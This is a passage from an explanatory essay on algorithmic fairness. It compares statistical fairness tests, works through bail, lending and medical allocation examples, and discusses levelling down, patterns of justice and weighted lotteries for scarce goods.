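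The tests can agree if Y=1 is equally common in both groups or if prediction is perfect. With perfect prediction, everyone with Y=1 gets a favourable decision and nobody else does, so neither group has any errors.

Choosing J can give a reason to disregard one of the failures, though it doesn't change this arithmetic. Heidari and colleagues interpret the conflict as one between moral assumptions. Separation assumes that people with the same true outcome have equal claims, while sufficiency assumes this of people with the same prediction. They think at most one of these assumptions is usually acceptable in a given context, so satisfying both tests is often unnecessary.

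This is convincing when people agree on U and J, as they probably would about the grader. When they disagree, as in the dispute over COMPAS, they can use the framework to identify what they disagree about, but not to decide who is right. Someone may also have good reasons to care about both tests. A court that owes defendants equal chances of release may also owe judges a risk score that means the same thing for every group, and no choice of J will let it provide both.

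In many decisions, neither separation nor sufficiency is the right test. If J is how long someone has waited or how ill they are, and Y is something else, both tests compare the wrong people, because they match people on Y or D rather than on J. Loi and colleagues accept that their principle may most often imply that neither test matters for fairness.

### Cash for schoolchildren and advice for racing drivers

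Loi and colleagues work through one case for each test. For separation, they use the city that gives cash to keep children in school. U is the cash and J is whether the child would otherwise leave early, so separation applies. Suppose 40 of 100 Black children and 20 of 100 White children would leave early. The city gives cash to three-quarters of the children who would leave and a quarter of the others.

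| | Black children | White children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would leave, and get cash | 30 of 40 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Would stay, and get cash | 15 of 60 (25%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Recipients who would otherwise leave | 30 of 45 (67%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |
| Refused children who would leave | 10 of 55 (18%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |

The first two rows satisfy separation, but the last two look unfair to Black children. More than half of the White recipients didn't need the money, and among children the city refuses, Black children are more than twice as likely to leave school as White children. Loi and colleagues admit that this is counterintuitive, but reply that violating either test is counterintuitive to some extent, so the choice should depend on which people have equal claims. Their reply seems right in this case. The programme is for children who would leave school, and equalising the last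 two rows would make those children's chance of help depend on their race.

The second row, children who would stay in school anyway and get cash by mistake, is more debatable. If the city thinks these windfalls don't matter morally, it can use the narrower test and equalise only the first row.

Loi and colleagues illustrate sufficiency with an imaginary company that lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car. After each client has driven alone for 10 hours, the company estimates their risk of a fatal crash and recommends either racing or not racing. The benefit is surviving the race, so U = Y. Loi and colleagues assume that clients advised to race have a claim to survive, and that clients who race against the advice have no comparable claim. The assumption draws loosely on T. M. Scanlon's view that an adequate warning can weaken a person's complaint about an injury. J is therefore the recommendation,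 D, and sufficiency requires clients who received the same recommendation to be equally likely to survive, whatever their group.

Loi and colleagues concede that their example isn't fully plausible. They call its moral theory unusual, and it leaves out the enjoyment of racing and every injury short of death. They chose the example to show that sufficiency could be the right test. They say it is hard to give a persuasive example in a few pages, but they expect better ones exist.

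We have good reason to want the recommendation to carry the same risk for everyone. If advice to race meant a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for men and 1 in 1,000 for women, women who relied on it would be accepting a danger they hadn't been told about. But this is a stronger reason to give accurate advice than to treat the advice as what justifies survival. Sufficiency also can't show whether the company warns off safe drivers from one group more often than those from another, just as it couldn't show what happened to the Buddhist students with A papers.

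Two other cases are more plausible. Loi and colleagues mention insurance, where people who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims whatever their group. Paying more is a recognisable reason to expect more back, although the premium may be unfair, as it was for the nurse who drove to night shifts. Heidari and colleagues describe an online course in which students who fail a difficult oral exam must wait a year to retake it. A model predicts from records of how students studied whether they will pass, and students use the prediction to decide when to take the exam. Passing is the benefit, and Heidari and colleagues think students are responsible for their predicted chances because these reflect how they studied. But students aren't responsible for how the model converts their study habits into a prediction, and if it does this badly, the study habits themselves would be a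 better choice of J.

### Equal errors in decisions about bail

Baumann and Heitz apply the whole procedure to courts' decisions to detain or release defendants before trial. They train a model on the COMPAS records to predict reoffending and average its results over ten random splits of the data. D=1 means detention, so the benefit is 1 − D, and Y=1 means the person would reoffend if released.

They set J to Y because they think people who would reoffend don't deserve release. That claim is doubtful, but their test needs only the weaker assumption that people who would not reoffend have equal claims to release. They regard unequal chances among people who would reoffend as morally irrelevant, so they compare only false positive rates, the share of people the court detains among those who would not reoffend.

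Detaining everyone with a predicted risk above 0.5 gave an accuracy of 0.668. The false positive rate was 0.35 for Black defendants and 0.21 for White defendants. The most accurate rule with equal false positive rates used a cut-off of 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.44 for White defendants. Its accuracy was 0.662, and both false positive rates were 0.30.

Equality therefore added about six mistakes per 1,000 decisions. The effect on defendants was much larger. Of every 1,000 people in each group who would not reoffend, the court would detain 50 fewer Black defendants and 90 more White defendants.

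Any equal pair of rates would pass the fairness test. The rate is 0.30 here because the goal is also to maximise accuracy, which means treating the detention of someone who would not reoffend as equally bad as the release of someone who would. A court that thought wrongful detention was worse would use higher cut-offs and detain fewer people in both groups.

### The levelling-down objection

Those 90 White defendants might ask why the court should detain them for the sake of equality. Here, the court can answer that its rule also spares 50 Black defendants. But it could also have equalised the rates, and satisfied the test just as well, by leaving the cut-off for Black defendants at 0.5 and lowering the one for White defendants until both rates were 0.35. That would wrongly detain 140 more White defendants out of every 1,000 who would not reoffend, and would spare no Black defendants.

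This is levelling down, the main objection to requiring equality between groups. An egalitarian can reply that equality is only one value among several, so a change can be fairer in one respect and still wrong overall. This reply is coherent, but it means that passing the test isn't enough to recommend a rule.

Equality can harm both groups, as in Baumann and colleagues' example of a cancer drug. Minority patients are more likely to suffer side effects because the clinical trials didn't represent them properly. The hospital treats everyone whose chance p of avoiding side effects is above 0.5, so it treats a smaller share of the minority. To achieve statistical parity, it could stop treating a majority patient with p = 0.6 and start treating a minority patient with p = 0.4. On the scale used earlier, where treatment is worth −0.8 × (1 − p) and no treatment is worth −0.4, each patient would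 lose 0.08, with the majority patient going from −0.32 to −0.4 and the minority patient from −0.4 to −0.48.

Part of the problem is that statistical parity measures treatments instead of health. But equality would still be the wrong requirement if the benefit were measured correctly. The hospital was already giving every patient the better option on the available evidence, so no other rule could improve the minority's expected health. The hospital could make the groups equal only by giving majority patients worse care. It would be better to run trials that include more minority patients, since this could lead to better predictions or a safer drug.

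### Patterns other than equality

Saying that people have equal claims doesn't commit anyone to levelling down, as Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*. Someone can hold that people who contributed equally ideally deserve the same, and still object to making some of them worse off to achieve this. Hertweck and colleagues call the rule for distributing the benefit among people with equal claims the pattern of justice.

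Let E_A and E_B be the average benefit in two groups among people with the same value of J. Baumann and colleagues give formulas for four patterns:

- **Equality:** make the difference between E_A and E_B as small as possible.
- **Maximin:** make the smaller of the two as large as possible.
- **Priority:** make k × (the smaller) + (the larger) as large as possible, where k is greater than 1.
- **Threshold:** keep both at or above a minimum, t.

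Suppose an employment service can run a programme in four ways, with these average benefits for jobseekers in equal need.

| Option | Group A | Group B | Difference | Smaller | Priority score (k = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 130 |
| 3 | 80 | 35 | 45 | 35 | 150 |
| 4 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 140 |

Equality favours option 1, although both groups would be better off under option 2 or 3. Maximin favours option 2. Priority favours option 3 when k = 2 and option 2 when k is more than 6. Maximin is the extreme case of priority, in which only the worse-off group counts. All four options meet a threshold of 20, options 2 and 3 meet a threshold of 35, and only option 2 meets a threshold of 38.

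None of these patterns is obviously correct. Maximin would rule out option 3 even though it gives group A 30 more points than option 2 and group B 5 fewer. Under a low threshold, the service could choose option 4 and leave group B with a fifth of what group A gets, even though the two groups have equal need. The priority formula gives a group of 50 people the same weight as a group of 5,000. All four patterns compare averages, so a group can do well while some of its members do badly.

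Baumann and colleagues also suggest a combination that would require equality only if it leaves no group worse off than it would be without any fairness rule. This excludes levelling down by definition. It would also exclude Baumann and Heitz's bail rule, because White defendants who would not reoffend do worse under that rule than under the single cut-off. People who think the Black defendants' gain justifies that loss need a different pattern, perhaps maximin.

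### What fairness costs the decision-maker

Maximin favours releasing every defendant, because that is the best rule for the worse-off group of defendants who would not reoffend. An organisation that adopts maximin therefore has to decide how far to pursue it at the expense of its other goals.

Hertweck and colleagues illustrate this with German credit records. They assume that a bank earns 10% interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults, so it profits only from applicants with at least a 91% chance of repaying. Their justifying attribute J is that the applicant would repay, and they measure fairness by the average benefit of whichever sex does worse. They test about 40,000 combinations of cut-offs for men and women and keep the Pareto-optimal ones, where neither profit nor fairness can improve without the other getting worse.

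The most profitable rule left women worse off than men. The fairest rule gave a loan to everyone who would repay, which in practice means approving nearly everybody. Most of the Pareto-optimal rules would have lost the bank money, but a few of the profitable ones were much fairer than the most profitable one and earned only modestly less. Hertweck and colleagues recommend looking at such rules before deciding, but say their framework offers no principled way to choose between them.

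An organisation can also settle for partial equality. Baumann and Heitz set a minimum for the ratio of the lower false positive rate to the higher one. In the bail example, a single cut-off gave a ratio of 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6, and full equality would be 1. Under US employment guidelines from 1978, each group's selection rate should similarly be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

Wilms and Heitz proved in 2026 that, for all these patterns, the Pareto-optimal rules give each group its own cut-off and give the favourable decision to everyone on one side of it. When nothing justifies a difference, a cut-off is best because the bank's expected gain from a loan rises in a straight line with the applicant's chance of repaying, and the applicant's expected benefit also follows a straight line. Any weighted sum of the two is another straight line, which crosses zero at most once, so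 the best rule approves everyone on one side of that point.

It may be the side with the less reliable applicants. Suppose group A has 100 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying and 100 with an 80% chance. A repaid loan is worth 1 to the bank and 1 to the borrower, while a default costs the bank 1 and the borrower 2. Group B also has 200 applicants, and the bank can't raise their total benefit above 40. To equalise the groups, it has to reduce group A's total from 110 to 40.

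| Rule for group A | Loans | Applicants' benefit | Bank's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve everyone | 200 | 110 | 140 |
| Approve only 57 of the more reliable applicants | 57 | 40 | 46 |
| Give everyone a 36% chance in a lottery | 73 | 40 | 51 |
| Approve only the less reliable applicants | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The bank can achieve equality with the fewest refusals by rejecting the 100 best applicants in group A. They have more to gain from a loan than the other applicants, so each refusal lowers the group's benefit the most. This is a particularly perverse form of levelling down, and it does nothing for group B. Under maximin, the bank would have no reason to do this and could approve everyone in group A.

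Equality can therefore require a decision-maker to give up much more than maximin does. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) found this in the German credit records. With separate cut-offs for each group, a lender following maximin could keep about 98% of its maximum gain, but one that eliminated the inequality kept less than 75%. The comparison is slightly uneven, because inequality can reach zero while maximin is always a matter of degree. The figures also depend on the values the researchers assigned to loans, refusals and defaults.

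Gupta and colleagues also tested lotteries, which give people with higher scores a better chance of approval instead of a guarantee. Under equality, lotteries often achieved better combinations of fairness and gain than fixed cut-offs, but under maximin they made little difference. These results seem to contradict Wilms and Heitz's finding that the best rules involve no lottery, but Gupta and colleagues compared their lotteries only with cut-offs that favour higher scores. In the table, the lottery also does better than the rule that favours reliable applicants, but worse than the rule that refuses them. A lender that finds it unacceptable to refuse reliable applicants, as most people would, may have good reason to consider a lottery.

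Separate cut-offs for men and women, or for Black and White applicants, may be illegal. Wilms and Heitz point out that a model can in effect apply them without using group membership, if other features are closely enough related to it. They also suggest using their results in discrimination cases, where a court may ask whether an organisation could have achieved its goal with less inequality. The Pareto-optimal rules mark the limit of what was possible, but some of them may have been illegal to adopt.

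## People with equal claims who get different results

A decision rule can pass the right fairness test and still treat people with the same claim differently. The city's support programme selected half of the people in high need in each group. If need is the justifying attribute, the rule was fair, yet 45 people got a place and 45 others with an equally strong claim did not. On one view, the city owed each of these 90 people at least a chance of a place.

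### Claims and lotteries

The philosopher John Broome developed an influential version of this view, in which a person has a claim to a good when others owe it to them, and fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Castro (2024), in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, lists Broome's examples of what grounds a claim: needs, general rights and debts of gratitude. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two suitable patients. A utilitarian would give it to whoever gains more and think nothing further is owed to the other patient. Broome thinks the other patient still has a claim, which the hospital has left unsatisfied.

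If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the hospital can satisfy their claims equally only by giving it to neither. Broome thinks this would be fair but wrong, because it also matters that people get what they have a claim to. As a compromise, he proposes a lottery, which gives each patient a chance of getting the kidney as a "surrogate" for the kidney itself. A 50–50 draw is no fairer than one that gives each patient a 49% chance and wastes the kidney 2% of the time, but it is better because it does more good.

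Broome also finds it implausible that a patient with a slightly weaker claim should have no chance at all, so he proposes weighting the lottery by the strength of claims. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, turn this into a procedure for allocating places one at a time. With c for the strength of a person's claim, in each round

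chance of getting the next place = c / (total of c for everyone still waiting).

Suppose three people have claims of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If there is one place, their chances are 50%, 30% and 20%. If there are two, their chances are 84%, 68% and 49%. The strongest claim is two and a half times the weakest, but with two places it brings less than twice the chance. Broome doesn't insist on exact proportions. Jain and colleagues require only that every claim bring some chance and a stronger claim a better one.

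### Equal rates and unequal chances

Holm (2023), in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness*, uses Broome's principle to interpret the statistical fairness tests. On his reading, the tests share a conception of fairness but differ on what gives someone a claim. Requiring equal false positive rates in bail decisions, for example, assumes that everyone who would not reoffend has an equal claim to release. Holm argues that claims must rest on true outcomes, not on predictions. This is plausible, since a patient's claim to a kidney comes from her need for one, whatever a model predicts.

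Castro and Loi object in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that equal rates for groups don't give individuals equal chances. Suppose an agency has 200 places for 400 people in equal need and fills the places as follows.

| | Women | Men | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Total | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

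The rates are equal by race and equal by sex, but Black men are four times as likely to get a place as Black women.

The agency could also compare each combination of race and sex, which Loi and colleagues suggest when the combination is socially salient. But comparing smaller groups doesn't solve the underlying problem, because most decision systems always give the same decision for the same inputs. If the agency selects everyone with a hospital stay on file, a Black woman with a stay on file is certain to get a place and one without has no chance, so no Black woman in the example has a 20% chance.

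Castro and Loi argue in *The Representative Individuals Approach to Fair Machine Learning* that we can still talk about chances if we assign them to hypothetical people who represent social roles. On their view, we owe it to each real person that their representative has an appropriate chance. This gives the group rates a clear meaning. But a woman who had no chance of a place may not see why an imaginary woman's chance should satisfy her.

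Castro's own revision of Holm's view makes fairness depend on why people lose. A lottery for a kidney can be fair even if physics determines who will win, as long as nobody loses for a reason like having no friends at the hospital. Similarly, a decision system treats equal claimants fairly if changing their race or sex would not have changed the result.

He illustrates this with a law school that admits applicants if a model predicts a first-year average above 3.7. The model predicts 3.8 for a White man with a college average of 3.5 and a test score of 150. Suppose that an equally able and conscientious Black woman would have had an average of 3.0 and a score of 145, because of the effects of race and gender on her record. The model would predict 3.5 for her, so the school would reject her. If only ability and conscientiousness give applicants a claim, rejecting her is unfair.

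Castro also distinguishes mistakes that could easily have gone the other way from those that could not. Suppose a school can select applicants by their two best scores from three tests or by their parents' education, and both methods are equally accurate. An able applicant rejected because of test scores had some bad days and could easily have done better, whereas one rejected because of their parents' education could not easily have had a different result. Error rates don't capture this moral difference. The distinction is hard to apply because a school would need to know how race and sex affect grades, and what would have happened in situations that never arose. Castro accepts that nobody can observe this directly, and recommends using group rates as evidence of it.

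### Should scarce goods go by lottery?

Randomising is a simpler way to give individuals a chance. Some public schools and medical schools have admitted students by lottery, and health services have used lotteries to allocate COVID-19 treatments. Jain and colleagues think many systems that allocate scarce goods should also use lotteries, and they add two arguments to Broome's.

Predictions of people's claims are very uncertain. In a census dataset that researchers use to test income predictions, 95% of people have the same recorded features as both some high earners and some low earners. A system that ranks such people and always picks the top few relies on differences that may not exist.

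The other argument for lotteries is that, without them, the same people may lose repeatedly. Jain and colleagues report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor of hiring tools, HireVue. Suppose ten employers each interview 25 of the same 100 equally good applicants. If they all use the same ranking, 75 applicants get no interviews. If each employer draws names at random, an average of about six get none (100 × 0.75¹⁰). The employers hold 250 interviews either way. However, ten unrelated ranking methods would spread the interviews just as well, so this argument supports varied ranking methods as much as lotteries.

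Randomising doesn't worsen outcomes when applicants are equally good, but it can make them much worse when some applicants are better than others. Holm's later paper, *Fair by chance?* (2026), discusses expensive treatments, such as immunotherapy, that help relatively few patients. He argues that a hospital should give each patient a chance of treatment that matches their probability of responding well, instead of treating everyone above a fixed cut-off. Suppose a hospital has 40 courses of treatment for 100 patients, of whom 40 have a 70% probability of responding and 60 have a 20% probability. The table gives the average results.

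| Rule | Treated in the 70% group | Treated in the 20% group | Patients who respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest probability first | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 28 |
| Holm's weighted chances | 28 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 22 |
| Equal chances for all | 16 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 16 |

Holm accepts that his rule may not get the therapy to as many responders as possible, and here it helps six fewer patients. But it gives the 12 responders in the 20% group a chance of treatment, which they would not otherwise have, although only two or three of them are likely to be treated.

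It's doubtful that fairness requires this. Holm's rule makes sense if a low probability of responding gives a patient a weak claim. But if only patients who would respond have a claim, 12 of the 60 people in the 20% group have a full claim and the other 48 have none, and the hospital can't tell them apart. Then people with equal claims have unequal chances, as in the 60–40 lottery between job applicants. Here the chances are 70% in one group and 20% in the other.

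A weighted lottery can also leave people with strong claims little chance of winning when many others have weak claims. Suppose ten patients have claims of strength 1 to a single treatment, and 1,000 others have claims of 0.05. The weak claims add up to 50 and the strong ones to 10, so the treatment goes to one of the ten only one time in six. Broome can reply that doing good matters more than fairness in this case. That is sensible, but someone then has to decide in each case how much good to give up for fairness.

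Some critics reject the framework because nobody can calculate how strong people's claims are. Jain and colleagues answer that every method of allocation faces this difficulty. However, some methods face it more than others. A hospital using a cut-off only needs to know whose claims are above it, while one using a weighted lottery needs a number for the strength of every patient's claim. The case for a lottery is strongest when claims are roughly equal, or when the differences between them are too small to measure reliably.

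### Luck that favours no group

Loi and colleagues don't require individuals to have equal chances. They define luck as anything, other than group membership, that affects a person's benefit and that J doesn't explain, such as having a hospital stay on file. Under fair equality of chances, such luck is acceptable as long as it favours no socially salient group. They think Broome's standard is too strong to explain the statistical tests, because most algorithms don't randomise.

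Their standard is much easier to meet, but it offers little to the 45 people in high need who missed out. The city can tell them only that the programme served the other group no better. Their complaint is stronger if they lose out repeatedly, as they will if every agency in the city relies on hospital records, and they may not belong to any socially salient group. Fair equality of chances is only a necessary condition of fairness, so it allows for this complaint but doesn't explain it.

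Other philosophers think the principle already demands too much. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its true probability of landing heads, then sending people at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm ignores the rooms and predicts heads if the labelled probability is above 0.5. No other method could predict better. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

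| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads, of those that land heads | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Predicted heads, of those that land tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Land heads, of those predicted heads | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The algorithm fails separation even though heads are equally common in both rooms. Hedden finds that it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria he considers. It satisfies only calibration within groups, which requires that, in each group, the proportion of people with a given risk score who turn out positive match that score. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, although violating them may be evidence of unfairness.

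Loi and colleagues reply that the rooms are not socially salient groups, so the example doesn't show that an algorithm can fairly violate separation between races. They reply the same way to the philosopher Long, who also argues against separation. This is a good answer if the example is meant as a strict counterexample, but it assumes that an otherwise fair pattern becomes unfair when the groups are socially salient, which Hedden's side would dispute.

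The choice of J explains some of the disagreement. The algorithm satisfies fair equality of chances if J is the coin's label, because people with the same label get the same prediction in both rooms, but not if J is how the coin lands. The label seems the right choice because nobody can know more about a coin before the toss. But an agency could often know more about real people if it collected better data about the group whose outcomes it predicts worst, so unequal error rates may be a sign of a problem it can fix.

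Beigang's example of age bias is harder to answer this way, because ethnic groups are socially salient. Suppose an algorithm wrongly flags 40% of innocent young people and 10% of innocent older people. If half of the innocent people in one ethnic group are young and only a fifth in another, it wrongly flags 25% of the first group's innocent members and 16% of the second's. Innocent people of the same age face the same risk of being flagged whatever their ethnicity, which supports Beigang's view. But if age doesn't justify the difference, comparing only people of the same age hides an inequality between people with equal claims. Both sides can agree on correcting the age bias, since that would also remove the ethnic gap.

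Calibration also has difficulties. Hedden imagines that each person has an unlabeled coin, with a 0.1 chance of heads for everyone in room A and a 0.3 chance for everyone in room B. An algorithm can be calibrated in both rooms only if it uses room membership. Many people would consider this unfair if the rooms were races. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and give up the requirement to ignore group membership. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* suggests that violating calibration is acceptable in some cases where the outcome is more common in one group, but doesn't endorse equal error rates as the alternative.

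In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship to what happens to people, and that we should instead examine how organisations use it. This is a serious objection to testing predictions alone, but a weaker one to testing expected benefit, provided the organisation measures what people actually gain or lose.

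### Why justice doesn't pick out the groups

If fairness concerns only some groups, one might hope that a theory of justice could identify them. It already specifies J, so perhaps every other attribute defines a group that deserves protection. Cangiotti and Loi prove that this is too demanding. Their proof has three premises, which they illustrate with criminal trials:

- Innocence is the only thing that justifies acquittal, so every other feature of a defendant is morally arbitrary.
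- A trial procedure is fair to groups if equally innocent or equally guilty defendants have the same chance of acquittal, whatever their arbitrary features.
- The procedure is deterministic, so some set of facts, X, settles each verdict. The court acquits when X = 1 and convicts when X = 0.

X covers everything that affects the verdict, including the evidence, the defendant's tone of voice and whether the judge is hungry. If the court sometimes convicts innocent people, some innocent defendants have X = 1 and others have X = 0. Then

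P(acquitted | innocent, X=1) = 1 and P(acquitted | innocent, X=0) = 0.

X is not innocence, so under the first premise it is morally arbitrary. The court has therefore treated two arbitrary groups of innocent people as unequally as possible. If the court makes mistakes only about guilty people, the same argument applies to them.

A procedure can avoid this only by being perfect, by giving everyone the same verdict, or by including some randomness. Randomness alone isn't enough, because a lottery weighted by the evidence would still give worse chances to innocent people if the evidence against them happened to look bad. A coin toss would avoid the problem, but it would ignore guilt altogether.

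The proof doesn't rule out fairness between particular groups. In an example based on theirs, a court tries 6,000 men, 2,000 of them guilty, and 4,000 women, 500 of them guilty. It can convict three-quarters of the guilty and a tenth of the innocent in both groups, which is fair between the sexes. But it convicts the 750 innocent defendants for whom X = 0 and acquits the other 6,750.

The first premise is the easiest to question. Evidence of guilt is usually connected to guilt, so it seems odd to call it arbitrary. Cangiotti and Loi reply that sex may also be correlated with guilt, and most people would still object to a court that convicted defendants for being men. A critic therefore has to explain what makes evidence different. Perhaps it is that good evidence, unlike sex, usually exists because of what the defendant did, though that explanation doesn't apply to the judge's hunger.

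Cangiotti and Loi see two ways to respond to the result. One is to give up on group fairness and just minimise injustice. The other, which they prefer, is to find a separate theory of which groups matter. Social salience could provide one, but its supporters would have to explain why salience matters morally, since a theory of J doesn't explain that.

### How shortfalls are spread

Hertweck and colleagues (2024) treat group tests as measures of how shortfalls from a just distribution are spread. The right test therefore depends on the theory of justice, which determines what counts as a shortfall.

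This matters most when the ideal isn't equality, as on the threshold view. Suppose 100 units are enough, and compare two groups of 100 people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most members | 95 people with 101 | 95 people with 99 |
| Other members | 5 people with 20 | 5 people with 200 |
| Average | 97 | 104 |
| Members with enough | 95% | 5% |

A test that compares each group's average with the threshold would pass group 2 and fail group 1, although almost everyone in group 2 has too little. Hertweck and colleagues would instead compare the share of each group that has enough.

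They make a similar criticism of maximin when it is applied to group averages, as in the formulas for patterns of justice. If the worst-off individuals belong to a group that does well on average, raising the lowest group average may not help them. Applying maximin to individuals avoids this problem but doesn't reveal group patterns. Suppose six equally talented workers, three from each of two groups, earn €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60 an hour. The lowest wage is €10 whether the groups alternate along the scale or one group has the three lowest wages, but the second arrangement looks much more like discrimination. Hertweck and colleagues therefore suggest also checking whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5%.

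These checks still require equality between groups, so an organisation could pass them by levelling down. Hertweck and colleagues discuss an alternative from Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, who would require a minimum for every group. For example, a city could aim for at least 90% of each group to have enough. If everyone in one group and 90% of another had enough, the city would meet that standard but fail a test of equal shares. Hertweck and colleagues think people can reasonably disagree about which standard is right.
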